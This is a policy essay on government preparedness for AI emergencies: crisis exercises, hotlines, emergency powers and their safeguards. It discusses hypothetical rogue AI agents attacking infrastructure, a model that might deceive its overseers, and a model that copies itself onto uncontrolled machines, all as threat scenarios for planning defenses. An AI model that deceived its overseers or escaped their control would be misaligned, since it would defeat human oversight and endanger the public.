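The speed of AI progress affects both when a government should act and how well it can expect to do. In the invented example below, a government gets one attempt at imposing a rule. Each year it waits, it becomes more likely to choose a good rule but less likely to be able to impose it.

| Year of action | Chance the rule is good | Chance of imposing it, slow progress | Chance of success, slow progress | Chance of imposing it, fast progress | Chance of success, fast progress |
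|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 19% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | 34% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 4% |

The government should act in year 3 if progress is slow, which gives it a 42% chance of success, and in year 2 if progress is fast, which gives it only a 20% chance. Waiting from year 2 to year 3 raises the chance of success by eight percentage points if progress is slow and lowers it by eight if progress is fast. A government that considers both equally likely therefore has no reason to prefer either year, while one that thinks fast progress more likely should act in year 2. A government that could revise its rule would have more reason to start early.

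The pace of progress also affects who will be in office when the government has to respond. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the new Congress will have had less than a year to act, under a president who opposes new limits. The government would probably rely on powers it already has, such as the export controls it used in June. An executive order could meet the deadline for preventing harm in a day, but it would leave the systems in the hands of the company or the president and give Congress little role. Fast progress might at least make the danger harder to ignore, and METR's report persuaded many people to expect automation sooner.

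If full automation takes until the 2030s, governments will have much more time. A new U.S. president will take office in January 2029, European regulators will have had several years to use their powers, and auditors will have learned from their early mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* describes roughly this future. Governments could more easily act before AI causes harm, but the public could still wait too long to object. AI could gradually take over tax-paying jobs, offices and police work, without a frightening event to bring lawmakers together. By the time the public objected, it might have less power to make a government listen.

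## Can a response in the public interest be prepared in advance?

Governments can prepare much of their response to an AI emergency in advance. They can decide who is told first, train the people who would assess the emergency, and draft the legal orders. It is harder to prepare a power that works within hours and is also difficult to abuse. The usual safeguards on emergency powers have a mixed record, and some work slowly compared with AI.

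### What crisis exercises show

RAND, a US research organisation, has run hundreds of simulated crises for officials, companies and academics, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) One scenario, Robot Insurgency, deals directly with loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

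When the game starts, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories, and they don't communicate.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

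Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right response would limit the damage to 20, the wrong one would allow 100, and measures that work against any attacker would limit it to 60. The government should then act on its best guess only if it is more than 50% sure. With three equally likely suspects, the expected damage from guessing is about 73, so the general measures are better.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

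These results are better evidence of what officials would lack than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The attack and the AI's responsibility for it were built into the scenario, so the game can't show how likely either is. The players also did not have to persuade a president who thinks the danger is a hoax. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups better tools, such as rapid attribution. Comparing groups with and without them could show whether the tools change decisions.

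A plan for one AI emergency may not suit another. In a biological scenario from the same series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed better surveillance for disease outbreaks and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, but neither would have helped much in Los Angeles.

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies that are racing each other. In 2024, its facilitators published their observations from 43 games run over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But the rules reflect what the designers already believed about AI, so this is weak evidence about the real world. The same applies to the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

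Governments can also run a good exercise and ignore the results. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It exposed confusion about which agency was in charge, and shortages of money and supplies. Officials had fixed little of this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

### Detection, escalation and drills

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how the US government could prepare. They imagine a model that speeds up AI research tenfold at a company determined to stay ahead of its rivals. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it and copy itself to another data centre. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

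Wasil and colleagues mostly propose ways to get such a warning to someone who can act on it. Officials would regularly interview developers' staff, and people trained to recognise an AI emergency would answer a hotline. Government auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. An emergency unit would assess the warnings and alert the president's security advisers. The government would decide beforehand which findings activate a plan and what each department does, then hold regular drills to find faults in the plan.

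China already has a general system of this kind. Its Emergency Response Law divides any emergency into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the system could deal with catastrophic risk. The examples in the table partly follow its proposals.

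| Phase | What it could involve for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Test for dangerous abilities, and decide in advance which results require which safeguards |
| Monitoring and early warning | Repeat the tests at set intervals, and watch the model's inputs and outputs |
| Response and rescue | Isolate the system or shut it down, and warn the people at risk |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Restore services, investigate, and correct the plan |

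Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to keep safety frameworks like those Western companies publish. The required frameworks would cover the first two phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That makes sense if prevention is easier than rescue, but it leaves the response phase underdeveloped. China's existing AI rules also deal mainly with content and ordinary security, so officials would have a familiar procedure but little experience using it on a model that resisted them.

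How a government should prepare depends on whether it could regain control of the AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A response plan can help in the first case. In the second, the government has to spend money beforehand on reducing what the AI can attack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting a system's deployment, its access to resources and its permissions. These limits would also make a recoverable incident easier to contain.

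### Building capacity and deferring the rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI think governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how. They call this strategy radical optionality. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base it on four assumptions:

- AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility that this kind of AI will arrive within ten years.
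- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay had a fifth, that the benefits would probably outweigh the risks. The published version leaves it out, which makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept, though Winter and Bullock still say they expect new technologies to do more good than harm.

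They want developers to report sensitive information to the government in confidence and publish the rest. Governments would test models, help companies protect their models from theft, and hire far more experts, perhaps including a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Regulators could also update legal definitions. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses a $100 million threshold but would let the Secretary of Homeland Security revise it every year.

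The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would put almost unlimited money and political effort into it. They argue that when so much is at stake, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth taking. This is persuasive about money, since the sums are small for a large government, but less so about political effort. A senator who uses up colleagues' goodwill on a hiring bill may have none left for a binding safety law.

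### The 23 recommendations

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that promotes innovation, published 23 recommendations in response to the open letter calling for a slower pace. The institute's researchers chose measures that would have little downside, or would still do some good, if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. They also tried to avoid creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

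One recommendation would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Several others would develop ways to check what a data centre is doing, including a data centre built so that outsiders could verify all its work. Such checks would help with the race between states. In the invented example, cheating became unattractive once the chance of detection passed one third. The plan would also tighten chip controls to keep the United States ahead, while using talks with China to write joint guidelines. China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, though the institute expects a larger lead to give Washington more bargaining power.

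The institute gives "pacing" a narrower meaning than a general slowdown. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research, or into putting existing AI to use. The company could keep working at full capacity, which should make the idea easier for the industry to accept. But the institute has not set the thresholds, and encouragement might not be enough for a company that believed it was about to win the race. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages.

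### Agreements on the shelf

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends that governments draft international agreements before a crisis. It found that crises usually bring existing arrangements into use and seldom produce new ones, which fits the theory of policy windows. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits chemicals that warm the climate. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so countries could agree fairly quickly once the politics allowed it.

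A draft for AI would settle the main obligations and leave some parts to be adjusted to the crisis. Countries would agree in advance on "red lines", such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, that would trigger particular procedures. Experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes would form rapid-response teams. Joint investigations could also establish who or what had caused an attack, the question that stopped the players in RAND's exercise.

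Drafting an agreement doesn't create the political will to sign it, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI. A direct line between governments for emergencies would require much less of him. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still enemies.

### One emergency, two governments

Suppose a US developer discovers that a model has copied itself onto computers the company doesn't control, though nobody has been hurt.

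In December 2026 the company would have no clear federal duty to tell anyone. Fist and colleagues describe two bills that would create one, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, but neither has passed. California's law might not apply unless the model had also deceived its developer or hurt someone. The EU's code of practice for AI developers gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and this incident would probably count as one.

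Those deadlines could be too long. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the number of copies doubles every six hours.

| Time allowed for a report | Where it applies | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 16 |
| 72 hours | New York from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act if it passes | 4,096 |
| 5 days | The EU code, for serious cybersecurity breaches | About 1 million |

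Real copying would slow down much sooner, because each copy of a frontier model needs expensive chips. If the number doubled every three days, there would be only two copies after 72 hours. The need for chips would also help officials find the copies, since most would have to run in large data centres with known operators.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Officials would have to improvise with powers made for other purposes. Export controls could cut off the original model's foreign users but wouldn't affect the copies. Even the AI Kill Switch Act mainly gives the government power over the company, which can't shut down a machine it doesn't control.

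Existing criminal procedure might work better. In April 2021 a federal court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private email servers without telling the owners first. The FBI could ask for a similar warrant to delete the copies, but it would need to know where they were and how to remove them.

The table compares this improvised response with a prepared one. The prepared government is an invention that combines several of the proposals.

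| | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | Whichever officials the company decides to call | An emergency hotline within two hours, then the president's advisers and congressional leaders the same day |
| Who judges how serious it is? | Several departments, relying on the company's engineers | One emergency unit, whose auditors already know the model |
| Who may order what? | Each department looks for a law it can use | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the developer and cloud companies to save records and isolate named machines |
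| Who checks the order? | A court, if someone sues | A judge on call within 24 hours, and Congress if the order is to last more than 14 days |
| What do other countries hear? | Whatever appears in the press | A warning over a direct line, with the technical details they need to look for copies |
| What happens afterwards? | Each department reviews its own work | Independent investigators publish a report, and the next drill tests the changes |

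The prepared government could still fail. Some copies of the model might be in countries that refuse to help, and the model might have read the emergency plan. The company might be wrong about what happened, which is a reason to limit the first order to named machines. But the government would lose hours rather than days to arguments about who was in charge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, describes the practical problem as mainly one of institutional questions, such as who decides that an incident is an emergency and who speaks to the public. Governments can settle these questions without predicting anything about AI.

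### Powers that are fast but hard to abuse

An official who can isolate any machine within hours could use that power against a political opponent. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be punishing the company for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They also note that people might want the government to be able to take the same kinds of action immediately in a real emergency.

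Suppose an AI emergency has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a power that lets the government act fast raises the chance of containing it from 30% to 60% (these numbers are invented). The power then lowers the yearly risk of disaster by 0.6 percentage points. If it also creates a 0.5% yearly risk of an equally harmful abuse, such as an AI-enabled coup, the net benefit is only 0.1 points. If safeguards halve the risk of abuse but slow the response, lowering the chance of containment to 55%, the net benefit rises to 0.25 points, so a somewhat slower power can be better.

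**Sunset clauses** end a power on a set date unless someone renews it. They work poorly when renewal is easy. Many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent the next year. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A sunset clause is much stronger if the person who holds the power can't renew it. The time before the power expires should also be short, since at the recent rate METR's time horizon would grow eightfold in a year.

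**Courts** can act quickly if the law is written to allow it. In an emergency, the US attorney general can approve a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An emergency power over AI could follow the same sequence with a shorter deadline. But that court usually hears only from the government, and has approved the great majority of requests. A judge who had to rule on a rogue model overnight would also depend on the government's experts, so the court would need its own technical advisers and a lawyer to argue the other side.

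**Notice to the legislature** lets members find out about an abuse, but they may be unable to stop it. In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and they could not override him. Congress would have more control if an emergency order ended after 14 days unless both chambers voted to extend it, because the president could not then keep the power by using a veto. But a divided Congress might let a necessary order lapse.

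**Access for several branches** would let Congress, the courts and independent auditors use AI systems as capable as the president's, so they could check the government's account of an emergency for themselves. Wider access would give spies more chances to steal a model, so these users should probably run it on secure government machines without holding copies of the weights.

**Whistleblower protection** requires few resources, but its value depends on who receives the report. California protects most employees of frontier developers who report a breach of the law. Its added protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage that risk. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect reports of substantial dangers even when no law had been broken. The bill would help a worried engineer warn the government.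 If the government was abusing an AI system, the engineer would need to be able to go to Congress or a court instead.

**AI that refuses unlawful orders** could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide. Winter and Bullock suggest measuring how reliably systems refuse such orders and banning officials from using unreliable ones. Even an accurate system could refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose it refuses 99% of unlawful orders and only 2% of lawful ones, and that 10 orders in 1,000 are unlawful. It would block about 10 unlawful orders and 20 lawful ones, so two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon want a way to override it, and whoever controlled the override could bypass the safeguard. The system could instead send the orders it refuses to a judge. It would also have to determine whether an order is lawful when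 government lawyers insist that it is.

Lawmakers can also reduce the conflict by limiting what the power allows officials to do. A power to stop a system is less useful to someone planning a coup than a power to take it over and use it. The June order against Anthropic used the power to stop, though officials could still use such orders to ruin a critic's business. A law could let the government isolate a model in an emergency but require separate approval from Congress before any agency used the model.

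Some preparation needs no new emergency powers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures that make harmful uses of AI more difficult, block the initial damage or help people recover from it. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these include better detection of intruders, spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. Spare equipment is also hard for a president to misuse against political opponents. These measures would be less effective against a highly capable AI system that kept finding new targets.

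### When preparation becomes an excuse

A government could use radical optionality to put off difficult decisions. It could hire experts, commission reports and hold drills for years while telling anyone who asked for binding rules that it was still preparing. Companies would have reason to encourage this, because taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support their measures anyway, because a ban on frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They accept that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but they do not say exactly which findings should trigger it.

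Whether preparation helps depends on how much it discourages action. Suppose an unprepared government has a 50% chance of acting in time and, if it does, a 40% chance of choosing a good rule. Its chance of success is 20%. Suppose preparation raises the chance of a good rule to 80% but gives politicians a reason to wait, so the chance of acting in time falls to 30%. The chance of success is then 24%. If the chance of acting in time fell below 25%, preparation would do more harm than good.

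The best protection against this is to decide in advance what will trigger action. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start automatically under predefined conditions, limited by courts and transparency rules. A legislature could do the same for ordinary safety rules, for example by requiring outside audits as soon as a model passes a stated threshold, unless lawmakers vote to delay them. Opponents, who can now block such rules by preventing a vote, would then have to win one.

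Someone independent also needs to decide when a trigger has been met. Anthropic's two statements in November about its threshold for automated research supported different conclusions, and a law that left the decision to the company would let it choose which statement counted.
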